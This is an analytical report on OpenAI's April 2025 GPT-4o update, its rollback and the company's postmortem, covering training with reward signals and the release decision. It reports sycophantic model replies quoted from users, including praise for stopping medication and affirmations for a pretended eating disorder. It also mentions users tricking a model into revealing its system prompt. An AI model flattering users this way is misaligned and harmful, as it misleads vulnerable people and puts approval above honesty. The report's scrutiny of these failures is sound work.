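# OpenAI's April 2025 Sycophancy Rollback and Its Account of Reward Signals

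## The April 2025 update and how ChatGPT models are trained

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind its chatbot, ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and endorsed ideas that could have harmed them. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In its public explanation of what had gone wrong, OpenAI described how it trains and tests its models. It attributed part of the problem to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on ChatGPT's answers.

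The updated model was GPT-4o, then the default in ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). OpenAI had added it to ChatGPT in May 2024 and kept changing it under the same name. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI's postmortem of 2 May 2025, reports five major updates in that first year, all concerned with personality and helpfulness. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

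### From release to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. That Friday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality", in a post that Neowin (2025) reproduced. In a short release note, OpenAI mentioned better timing in saving memories (facts about a user that ChatGPT keeps between conversations), stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". The company later conceded that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected little difference.

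On Saturday, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that Altman had already admitted the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattering) and promised a fix. Over the weekend, users posted many complaints and screenshots on X and Reddit. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?*, collected some of the top-ranking Reddit posts. In one, a user asked, "Is ChatGPT love bombing me?" In another, a user reported that the model had taken him for a prophet in under six messages.

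OpenAI staff spent those two days watching usage data and user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April they had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", as VentureBeat (2025) reported.

Late the same night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Developers can change these instructions quickly because doing so requires no retraining. OpenAI did not publish its system prompts, but users can sometimes trick a model into repeating them, and one user had captured this one before and after the change. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared the two versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt told the model to "try to match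 the user's vibe". The new one told it to "engage warmly yet honestly with the user" and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

According to a correction Willison added to his comparison, OpenAI confirmed that the line about the user's vibe had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt since long before the flattery began. On Monday, Aidan McLaughlin, who designs model behaviour at OpenAI, had pointed to the system message, writing that the company had launched with one that had "unintended behavior effects" and had found "an antidote". Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, said in remarks summarised by The Decoder that a new prompt could not be enough because, once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in its weights, the numerical values that determine its output,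 and an instruction does not remove it.

On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began replacing the model itself. The rollback took about 24 hours because, the company said, it wanted to keep the service stable. Altman posted on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and would reach paying users later that day (quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, 2025).

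OpenAI wrote only that it had returned to the "previous" version of GPT-4o. This was most likely the version of 27 March 2025, the preceding update in its release notes. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the AI-education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a version from November 2024 instead, which fits OpenAI's wording less well. Restoring the March version would be awkward for OpenAI, because Altman, its chief executive, had just described "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" as the problem, and that would include the March update.

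OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on Tuesday 29 April. The company admitted that it "fell short" and had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison (2025), in a piece also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called the brief post "relatively thin". The postmortem followed on Friday 2 May, a week after the release, and nearly everything outsiders know about how the update was trained comes from it.

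### The answers that users shared

In one of the sillier examples, a Reddit user asked ChatGPT about a business that would sell literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea "genius" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift" in a response quoted by Willison, and the user reported that it had advised investing $30,000. In a story CNN (2025) described as "clearly made-up", another user claimed to have diverted a runaway trolley to save a toaster, sacrificing three cows and two cats. ChatGPT replied that the user had "prioritized what mattered most to you in the moment".

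Another user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and had gone through a spiritual awakening. The reply began, "I am so proud of you," and went on to honour the user's "journey". It is unclear whether the user was sincere. The BBC's Tom Gerken, in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, attributed the exchange to the user's own account on Reddit, and OpenAI declined to comment on it.

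The most alarming of the widely shared exchanges was a test. An X account critical of AI companies entered a message from an imaginary person who had stopped taking medication and left their family, believing that the family was sending radio signals through the walls. The reply, which VentureBeat printed in full, included "good for you" and "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". VentureBeat's reporter called the message an "example prompt", and a later VentureBeat article described the user as "pretending". Retellings tend to omit that detail. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), for example, says only that a user "claimed" these things. In another test, which DeepLearning.AI's article took from Bloomberg, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and received several, including "I celebrate the clean burn of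 hunger".

This test is still good evidence about the model. ChatGPT had no way to know that the person was pretending, and someone in a real psychotic episode who typed the same words could have received much the same reply. But screenshots are poor evidence of how often ChatGPT gave such replies, because people post the answers that startle them, often without the earlier conversation or any custom instructions that might have shaped the reply. One user posted several screenshots of a conversation that ended, in the user's words, in an "open endorsement" of terrorism. VentureBeat repeated this claim, one of the gravest, without quoting ChatGPT's answer.

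Even a rare fault would matter because, by OpenAI's figure, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The update reached at most that many people, since it was fully in place for only about three days before the rollback began and users could choose other models. Still, if one in ten thousand weekly users had received a dangerous answer, that would have been 50,000 people.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

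The postmortem also serves as an introduction to how a company trains a chatbot. Jessica (2025), an academic who writes on a Columbia University statistics blog, recommended it for that purpose in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, though she added that "many concrete details are lacking".

Training begins with pre-training, in which a neural network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage plausibly, but it is a bad assistant because a plausible continuation of a question may be another question rather than an answer.

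Post-training turns the base model into one that answers prompts. OpenAI wrote that for each GPT-4o update, it takes a pre-trained model and first applies supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by people and existing models. This training adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more probable.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a set of reward signals scores each one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over many prompts, the model moves towards whatever scores well, including behaviour that nobody intended to reward.

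OpenAI uses several signals at once because no single one captures a good answer. In choosing them, the company wrote, it asks whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules and whether users like them. It added that the relative weighting of the signals shapes the model that comes out. OpenAI has not published the formula, but the simplest way to combine signals is a weighted sum:

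R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is the score that one signal gives an answer, each w is the weight of that signal, and R is the total that training pushes upwards. In an example with invented numbers, a blunt, accurate answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for how much users like it, while a charming, less accurate answer to the same question scores 0.5 and 0.9. If correctness has a weight of 0.8 and liking 0.2, the accurate answer wins by 0.80 to 0.58. With equal weights, the charming answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65, so training pushes the model towards the charming answer instead, even though the individual scores haven't changed.

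### From a click to a reward

The April 25 update added a reward signal based on thumbs feedback, the optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are hard to use directly because each one rates an answer that a user has already read, while reinforcement learning produces huge numbers of new answers that no user will see and that need scores immediately.

The usual solution in the field is a reward model, a second model that learns to predict a human judgement. The developer collects past conversations in which users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and trains the reward model to estimate the probability p of a thumbs-up from the prompt and the answer alone. In a standard version of this training, the penalty is −log p when the user clicked thumbs-up and −log(1 − p) when the user clicked thumbs-down, so the penalty is largest for a confident wrong prediction. Once its predictions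 fit the recorded clicks reasonably well, the reward model can score any new answer. That score can serve as one of the r terms in the sum, so the chatbot learns from an estimate of approval extrapolated from the users who clicked.

OpenAI has not confirmed that it did this. In the postmortem, it mentioned "an additional reward signal based on user feedback" but did not explain how clicks became scores. DeepLearning.AI's article uses the term "reward models" when summarising OpenAI's account, but neither of OpenAI's two posts uses it.

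### The written rule against flattery

When OpenAI chooses reward signals, it takes into account its published rules in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) defines as a document setting out how the company wants its models to behave. The version in force, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), was dated 11 April, two weeks before the update, and included a rule headed "Don't be sycophantic". Under this rule, the assistant is there "to help the user, not flatter them or agree with them all the time". Its answers to factual questions should not change with how the user phrases them. When users ask for a critique of their work, it should act as "a firm sounding board" and not as "a sponge that doles out praise".

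In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that doesn't follow the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern. A warm reply that doesn't mention the pattern breaks the rule. The company also ruled out white lies.

The rule was a default that users could switch off only by explicit instruction. Seeming to hope for praise did not count, so the answers about the toaster and the radio signals clearly broke the rule. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, pointed out the conflict in Fortune while the rollback was still under way. The rule was not new, as The Decoder had reported the sounding-board passage before OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February.

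However, a rule in the Model Spec can affect a model only through example answers, reward signals or instructions, where it competes with everything else the developer is training for. OpenAI acknowledged in the document's opening pages that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Testing before release

After training a candidate model, OpenAI tests it in several ways before release. Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of prompts, without live users, and score its answers. These sets cover areas including mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Expert staff also spend time talking to the model to judge how it behaves. OpenAI calls this a "vibe check" internally. Separate safety evaluations can block a release. At the time, they focused on harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, and they also checked how the model answered questions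 about suicide or health.

The last step is an A/B test, in which OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and compares it with the current version on thumbs feedback, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. OpenAI therefore used thumbs feedback both to train the April 25 update and to help evaluate it. The A/B results were favourable, and OpenAI released the update although some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

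OpenAI also publishes a system card, a document that describes a model's safety testing, for what it calls "big new launches." The company did not class the April 25 update as one, and the update's entry in the release notes was three sentences long.

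## What OpenAI said about the reward signals, and what it left out

OpenAI was at fault in this episode, and only it had the training data, the reward signals and the test scores. Outsiders could therefore check its two posts only against each other and against remarks by its staff. The posts still deserve a fair amount of trust, because several of their admissions hurt the company and it had little reason to invent them. But OpenAI also chose how much detail to give, and it was vague about some of the most important points.

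### How the explanation changed

On Sunday 27 April, before anyone at OpenAI had explained the problem, Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" in a post but did not say what in them had caused it. He added that OpenAI would share what it had learned "at some point", Fortune reported.

The next day, McLaughlin named the system message as a cause. OpenAI did not repeat this in either post, and it later ruled out the line about matching the user's vibe as the cause. McLaughlin may still have been partly right. If training had made the new model eager to please, it could have followed that old instruction much further than its predecessor did, and the prompt would then have worsened a problem in the weights. OpenAI did not discuss that possibility.

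On Tuesday 29 April, OpenAI shifted its explanation to training. It wrote that it starts from the principles in its Model Spec and teaches models to apply them by "incorporating user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback", using the present tense to describe a routine practice. OpenAI presented the mistake as one of degree, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It did not mention reinforcement learning or identify any particular change to the training. A day later, Willison found the post's presence on OpenAI's news site more notable than its contents, and he was still guessing at what the fix had involved.

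Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, also took questions on Reddit that week. She conceded that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance", as quoted by Georgetown Law. Georgetown Law and Franzen (2025), in *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o*, both took her to mean the way OpenAI had used feedback from users, but they quoted only a few words of her answer. On their reading, her account agrees with the 29 April post that OpenAI had used feedback crudely, and she did not suggest that using it was new.

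On 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update had "introduced an additional reward signal based on user feedback", and specified the thumbs data. Three days earlier, it had presented thumbs feedback as part of how it trains its models. OpenAI also now gave a wider range of possible causes, listing user feedback, memory and fresher data among the changes that might have contributed.

According to *Personality and Persuasion*, an essay in Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, OpenAI said in public, on Reddit and in private conversations that the flattery came "at least in part" from overreacting to thumbs feedback, and that nobody had intended it. This part of OpenAI's account stayed the same from Tuesday onwards.

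### Whether the thumbs reward was new

Most readers of the postmortem thought this was the first time OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. Willison (2025) was surprised by this, because OpenAI had been collecting the clicks for a couple of years. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, also said that the company had not added a reward from thumbs data before.

The two posts can both be accurate if OpenAI had long used thumbs feedback in some other part of training and made it a direct reward only in this update. For example, it might have used the feedback to pick good conversations for the model to imitate during supervised fine-tuning. The postmortem's wording favours this reading, since OpenAI described the change as an attempt to "better incorporate user feedback", which implies that it was already incorporating some.

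Two other readings are possible, though less comfortable. OpenAI may already have had a reward based on thumbs feedback and added another, which would be consistent with the word "additional". Or it may have worded its 29 April statement loosely and described a practice only weeks old as routine. It seems most likely that only the direct reward was new, but that reading depends on a single adverb, and OpenAI could have settled the matter with one more sentence.

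Altman's reference to more than one update is harder to explain. If the March update also made the model too flattering, a reward that OpenAI added in April cannot explain that. The postmortem is consistent with an earlier problem, since OpenAI wrote that the April 25 update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic" and that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The thumbs reward could therefore explain at most an increase in sycophancy. OpenAI did not explain in either post why GPT-4o had flattered users before then.

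Users' preferences may also have reached the model through side-by-side comparisons. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* (February 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers to their queries and used the users' choices to train updates to GPT-4o. It does not say which updates. OpenAI's postmortem mentions side-by-side comparisons only as something the company measures in A/B tests. If OpenAI was training on them before April 2025, users' approval was already shaping the model by a second route. In that case, the comparisons may even have been part of the primary reward signal, which OpenAI credited with restraining flattery. This is speculation, though nothing in the postmortem rules it out.

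### The causal claim, step by step

OpenAI set out its theory of the failure in two short paragraphs. With the hedges left in, the argument runs as follows.

1. OpenAI had several "candidate improvements" for the update. They concerned user feedback, memory and fresher data, "among others".
2. Each of them "had looked beneficial individually".
3. OpenAI combined them. Its "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined".
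4. "We believe in aggregate", the company wrote, that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".
5. User feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and so was "likely amplifying the shift".
6. Users' saved memories made sycophancy worse "in some cases", although OpenAI had no evidence that memory "broadly increases it".

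OpenAI stated plainly that it had added the thumbs reward, but hedged every claim about what the reward had done. Hedging was reasonable for a company writing a week after the release, and better than false confidence, but it means the postmortem offers only a hypothesis about the reward's effect.

The favourable results for individual changes don't show that the changes were harmless until OpenAI combined them. OpenAI admitted elsewhere in the postmortem that none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, so a change could have made the model more flattering and still looked beneficial when tested alone. If users liked the flattery, it might even have improved the results. The reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have caused nearly all the sycophancy by itself.

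The fourth step raises a related difficulty. If OpenAI did not track sycophancy before release, it is unclear how it knew that its primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check. It may have had research results, since it mentioned separate research on mirroring (a model copying the user's tone or views) and emotional reliance. It may also have inferred this because earlier versions had flattered less and relied more on that signal. These are very different kinds of evidence, and OpenAI did not say which it had.

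It is also unclear how all of the changes could have weakened a reward signal. Adding the thumbs reward would reduce the other rewards' share of the total, but fresher data and memory are not rewards. Fresher data might have given the model more agreeable examples to start from, and remembered facts about a user might have given it more to flatter the user about. In both cases, there would have been more sycophancy for the primary reward signal to counteract, even though its weight had not changed. These are guesses at what OpenAI meant by "weakened the influence", which could describe several different faults.

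OpenAI did not report testing this theory with an ablation, the standard method, in which the developer retrains the model with one change removed to see whether the problem goes away. It also did not report the reverse test, which adds a single change to the old version to see whether the problem appears.

OpenAI's postmortem is consistent with two explanations of the sycophancy, which call for different fixes. Suppose, hypothetically, that the old version flatters the user in 10 of 100 test conversations and the full update does so in 50. If adding only the thumbs reward to the old version raises the count to 48, the reward caused nearly all of the increase, and OpenAI should drop it or reduce its weight. If the thumbs reward alone raises the count to 14, the memory change alone to 12 and the fresher data alone to 11, most of the increase came from combining the changes. OpenAI could then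 perhaps keep the reward, provided that it tests the combined model properly.

Three changes, each present or absent, give eight possible models. OpenAI had at least two of them, the old version and the full update, and may have had more, since it wrote that it tests adjustments independently before combining them. If it still had those partial versions, it could have tested them for sycophancy without any retraining. With even less work, it could have run flattering and frank answers to the same prompts through each reward signal and compared the scores. OpenAI may have based its remark that user feedback can favour agreeable answers on a check of that kind, or only on the published research. A week was probably too short for a full set of ablations, but it was long enough for some of these tests.

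### What is missing

OpenAI left out of both posts at least eight things that an outsider would need in order to judge this account.

| What is missing | What OpenAI disclosed | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| What the primary reward signal was | OpenAI wrote that it had held sycophancy in check | Expert raters' judgements, a score for following the Model Spec and users' own preferences would each fail for different reasons |
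| The weights of the signals | That relative weighting shapes behaviour | Without them nobody can tell whether a small reward tipped the balance or OpenAI gave approval a large share |
| How clicks became scores | That the reward was "based on" thumbs data | A reward that only penalised thumbs-down would push a model in a different direction from one that also sought thumbs-up |
| How much data OpenAI used, and from whom | Nothing | People who click may differ from the many who never do |
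| Test results | That offline evaluations "generally looked good" and A/B users seemed to like the model | Outsiders cannot see how large the apparent gain was, or whether it was worth having |
| The other changes | "Among others" | An unnamed change could be the main cause |
| Evidence for the causal claim | An "early assessment" | With no ablation, other developers cannot tell which practice to avoid |
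| Whether OpenAI later removed the thumbs reward | OpenAI wrote that it was revising how it collects and uses feedback | A rollback withdraws one model and leaves the company free to train the next one in the same way |

OpenAI's account left out how clicks became scores. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, inferred in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict users' clicks, which he called unusual but feasible. A textbook reward model is trained on pairs, in which a person sees two answers to one prompt and chooses the better one, whereas a thumbs click rates a single answer. In a pair, the topic and the person's mood are the same for both answers, so the choice reflects differences between the answers. A single click may also reflect the user's good mood or an easy question, and the reward model has to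 separate these effects from the user's opinion of the answer.

Who gave the thumbs feedback matters as much as how many people gave it. Lambert had long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up, whereas people press thumbs-down out of obvious frustration. He also quoted John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, who called it an "important and understudied" question whether the person who judges an answer should be the person who wrote the prompt. Schulman thought that sycophancy probably results when they are the same person, especially when that person is the user. A hired rater has no stake in hearing that someone else's business plan is brilliant. Thumbs feedback always comes from the user, who does have a stake, so the concern fully applies to it. Whether it also applied to the primary reward signal depends on who made the judgements behind that signal.

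OpenAI defended the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal by writing, "A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong." It made no comparable claim about a thumbs-up, which was the main concern of people who worried about the reward.

OpenAI's promise to revise how it uses feedback also leaves unclear whether it removed the reward signals. OpenAI aimed to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" but did not define the term. A developer could measure it by asking people months later whether ChatGPT's advice had served them well, or by tracking how often they come back, though a person might come back daily because the model flatters them.

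The Georgetown brief of July 2025 contains the fullest list of questions that anyone outside OpenAI had compiled. Four former senior technologists from the US Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote it. They asked what OpenAI had known about sycophancy before 25 April, who had approved the release, how the update had scored on the company's internal measures compared with earlier models, and what score it had needed to pass. They also asked about internal reports of sycophancy, and whether OpenAI had told the people who received sycophantic answers that they had been talking to a faulty model.

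In its brief, Georgetown Law asked which model parameters and training data OpenAI had changed after the rollback, and what testing had confirmed that the changes worked. It found only "high-level summaries" of the fixes and no arrangement for independent verification. It also pointed out that researchers had already published test sets for sycophancy, so OpenAI could have reported results that others could compare. Georgetown Law did not ask what the primary reward signal was or whether OpenAI still used the thumbs reward, although OpenAI's whole explanation depends on those two signals.

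### Why a company might keep such details back

OpenAI gave no reasons for the omissions. Some are easy to supply, and they vary in how much they would excuse.

The simplest explanation for the missing causal evidence is that OpenAI had not run the ablations and did not know the cause. A company that waits until it is certain may publish nothing. This would explain why the evidence was missing in early May, but it becomes less convincing with every month that passes.

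Competition would explain why OpenAI left out the weights, since a company that had spent years tuning its mix of rewards would not want to publish it. Chatbot developers all start from similar text and use broadly similar methods, and much of what makes one model more pleasant to use than another is how its developer scores answers. Lambert thought that personality was becoming more important as the industry grew more competitive, and he described training on human feedback as an art.

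Publishing more detail could also help people manipulate the model. If OpenAI disclosed how many clicks it used and how it filtered them, a group that wanted ChatGPT to favour a product or a political view could better estimate how much coordinated clicking it would need. But OpenAI had already revealed that clicks feed into training, so withholding the rest adds only a little protection.

Legal risk gave OpenAI another reason to withhold detail. By February 2026, The Decoder reported, a California judge had ordered the consolidation of 13 lawsuits against the company over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered breakdowns, and in at least one case killed someone else. A cautious lawyer reading a draft of the postmortem would have seen that a detailed statement of what the company rewarded, and what it knew about the effects, could become evidence. A plaintiff's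 lawyer would also ask most of Georgetown Law's questions.

These reasons better explain why OpenAI left out numbers than why it left out simple facts. It could have briefly described its primary reward signal, such as the judgements of trained raters, without giving rivals anything useful. It could also have said whether it still used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward. Of these reasons, only legal caution would explain its silence on that point, because removing the reward would look like an admission of fault and keeping it would look reckless.

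### How experts received the postmortem

The postmortem was received warmly, partly because expectations had been low. Willison, who had found the 29 April post thin, was "delighted" with it and compared it to "a good outage postmortem", the report engineers publish after a service fails. The comparison is fair to its detail and plain admission of error but too generous about cause, because a good outage report usually traces the failure to a fault that the engineers have confirmed.

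Lambert predicted that people would cite the postmortem as one of the best summaries of how a leading developer decides on a release. He was more interested in its "hints" about training, and he concluded that OpenAI had taken a risk by training directly on user data without enough controls. He also gave the company credit for its Model Spec, because people could hold it to a published rule against sycophancy. He preferred such a document to the details of a system prompt, whereas Willison wanted OpenAI to publish its system prompts, as Anthropic does, but neither document would have revealed the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

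Lowe, who had been criticising OpenAI over the episode, said he was glad the company had written it up, but warned that "including thumbs up data at all is risky" because he did not think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong. OpenAI did not go that far. It treated the thumbs reward as a useful signal that had upset a balance, which implies that a better balance would make it safe, whereas Lowe doubted that the signal belonged in training. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, predicted more bluntly that the company's way of training on user feedback would inevitably cause more such incidents.

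Franzen quoted Andrew Mayne, another former employee, on an early dispute with a colleague over whether a sample prompt should call for a "polite" or a "helpful" assistant. Mayne showed the colleague that a model told only to be helpful became so compliant that a user could steer it into sexual content within a few turns. The anecdote is only loosely relevant because it concerns a prompt and not a reward, but it makes OpenAI's theory of small changes adding up more believable by showing how much one word can change a model's behaviour.

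Lambert reported that a surprising number of respected people in his circles believed OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and retreated only because of the outcry. He disagreed, saying that for the people he had talked to who train model behaviour at several companies, retaining users "isn't remotely on their radar". This is useful evidence about the people who do the training, but it doesn't cover the executives who choose which measures of success count.

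Others thought the postmortem contained too little information to judge what had happened. John Pressman, an independent writer on AI, argued that outsiders could not tell whether the cause was a deployment mistake or something far more serious, and that this uncertainty was a bigger problem than the flattery. He was right that outsiders could not assess OpenAI's explanation of the cause, although the company disclosed much more about its decision to release the model.

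Retellings of the story dropped OpenAI's hedges. Franzen, writing on the day of the postmortem, noticed that OpenAI had not blamed the thumbs data outright, but he also wrote that the company had earlier admitted to overweighting thumbs-up responses. On 29 April it had admitted only to focusing too much on "short-term feedback". Georgetown Law stated as fact that OpenAI had given heavier weight to user satisfaction. It quoted the company's line about "these changes" weakening the primary reward signal, but left out the words "we believe in aggregate" and placed the quote directly after a sentence about thumbs feedback. As a result, OpenAI's tentative explanation involving several changes reads as an established finding about thumbs feedback alone.

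Lambert's account became more certain in the same way. In May 2025 he wrote that it "seems as if" OpenAI had trained a reward model on the clicks, and that this model had "likely" proved too easy to exploit. Later, in *Lecture 9* of his course on training with human feedback, he praised the postmortem as "unusually candid" and told students that the thumbs signal had reached the model through a reward model and had "overpowered the primary rewards". He presented only his explanation of why this had happened as his own intuition.

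## How the update was approved, according to OpenAI and its employees

OpenAI admitted in its postmortem that it had released the April 25 update although some of its own testers had doubts. For six months, the postmortem was the only detailed account of the decision. In November 2025, the New York Times published an investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Those employees confirmed most of what OpenAI had conceded, but some contradicted the company on whether staff had noticed the sycophancy before the release.

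### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update "generally looked good", and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers, however, had said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but released it because of the users' response. In its postmortem, the company called this decision "the wrong call".

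Safety evaluations could block a release, but OpenAI did not yet treat a model's personality as grounds for blocking one. It admitted that its process for reviewing general behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than its process for the safety risks it tracked. Testers who disliked how the model talked therefore had only their impressions to set against several sets of scores. None of those scores measured sycophancy, because OpenAI had not yet built its research on related problems into its release tests.

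OpenAI also gave a reason why the testers' objection had been so vague. It wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing" because some testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. It did not say how many testers had objected, what they had seen or who made the final decision.

### The employees' account

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, each from a slightly different training recipe, to improve its science, coding and vaguer traits such as intuition. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests and gave those to some users in an A/B test. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to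 it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did a vibe check on HH. A member said the team had found that HH seemed off, as it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. But "performance metrics won out over vibes", the reporters wrote, and OpenAI released HH.

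OpenAI had described one candidate model going through a series of checks, but according to the employees, several versions competed. This makes the A/B test more dangerous. A single flattering model may pass a test of whether users like it, but when several models compete, the most flattering one has an advantage over the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three versions are equally useful and that usefulness alone would bring back 60 of every 100 users the next day. If flattery brings back another 0, 1 and 3 users respectively, the third version wins, and OpenAI could not tell from the result that flattery was the reason.

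The order of the tests may have mattered too. OpenAI listed the vibe check before the A/B test, whereas Hill and Valentino-DeVries put it afterwards. If they are right, the testers were objecting to a model that had already won the A/B test, and anyone who wanted to stop it had to argue against a result that pleased the product team. The two accounts may not conflict, though, because OpenAI's list may not have been in strict order.

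On the Monday after the release, the ChatGPT teams gathered in a "war room" at the company's San Francisco headquarters to find the cause. They concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI published a similar explanation that Friday, but hedged it and included other changes that it thought might have contributed. The reporters did not attribute the teams' finding to anyone in particular. The finding could refer to the thumbs reward or to a larger share of well-liked conversations among the training examples.

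The employees also said that OpenAI had begun work on evaluations for sycophancy but had not finished them. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and some AI experts told the newspaper they were astounded that OpenAI had none in place.

### Whether anyone flagged sycophancy

The Slack channel is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention the channel between the vibe check and the release in their account, which suggests that it existed before the release, but they don't give a date. If Model Behavior created it after 25 April, the two accounts don't conflict.

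If the channel came first, OpenAI's sentence could still be narrowly true. Staff may have discussed sycophancy among themselves without recording it as a finding in the release review. "Flagged as part of" testing could even mean that nobody had told the testers to look for it. Or the testers may have made one complaint that OpenAI and the reporters later described differently, since over-the-top validation is both a matter of tone and a clear example of sycophancy.

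That last possibility seems the most likely, but it does not help OpenAI much. The company described its testers as experienced designers who had "internalized the Model Spec", which contained a rule against sycophancy. Just before the release, Crouse (2025) recalled in *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* that members of the model behaviour team had told The Verge in February that they wanted to get rid of "empty praise" and make ChatGPT less of a "people pleaser". People who had set out to remove flattery would probably have recognised it in HH.

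What the team told the people who made the decision is still unknown. If the decision-makers were told that the model was sycophantic, they released a model that they had reason to think broke a published rule. If they heard only that it felt off, they ignored a vague misgiving, which is a more ordinary mistake. The Decoder's retelling, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, reports that the team "warned against the release", but Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote only that the team had found HH off.

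### Daily return as a measure of success

OpenAI had listed "usage patterns" among the things it compares in A/B tests, but it did not say which patterns or how the update had scored on them. According to the four employees, HH did well on a usage measure that the product team had spent two years establishing. This makes the decision easier to understand, since HH had also done well on stated preferences.

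Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI had hired an audience-measurement company to track, among other things, how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial inside OpenAI, which had until then judged its work by whether a demonstration impressed people. Colleagues asked him why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

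Those employees said OpenAI used return rates to choose between finished versions. None of the reporting shows that it used them as a reward during training, and the two practices differ in how strongly they shape a model. Reinforcement learning needs an immediate score for every answer, but whether someone returns the next day depends on the whole conversation and on much else in that person's day. A developer could train a reward model to predict returns from a conversation, but no employee in the published reports said that OpenAI had done so.

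Choosing between versions of a model generally changes it less than reinforcement learning can. If five versions vary at random along a bell curve, the best will on average beat the mean by about 1.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the mean). Reinforcement learning can push a model much further because it makes many small adjustments in the same direction. Still, the effects of repeated choices add up. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. If it kept the training recipes that brought people back each time, it could have moved steadily towards a more flattering model without ever using return visits as a reward in training.

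Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI "turned a dial" that made usage go up, which could cause some confusion. The Decoder later read their investigation as suggesting that the company had "systematically optimized" ChatGPT for retention. That arguably describes how OpenAI chose HH, but the evidence doesn't show that OpenAI trained the model that way.

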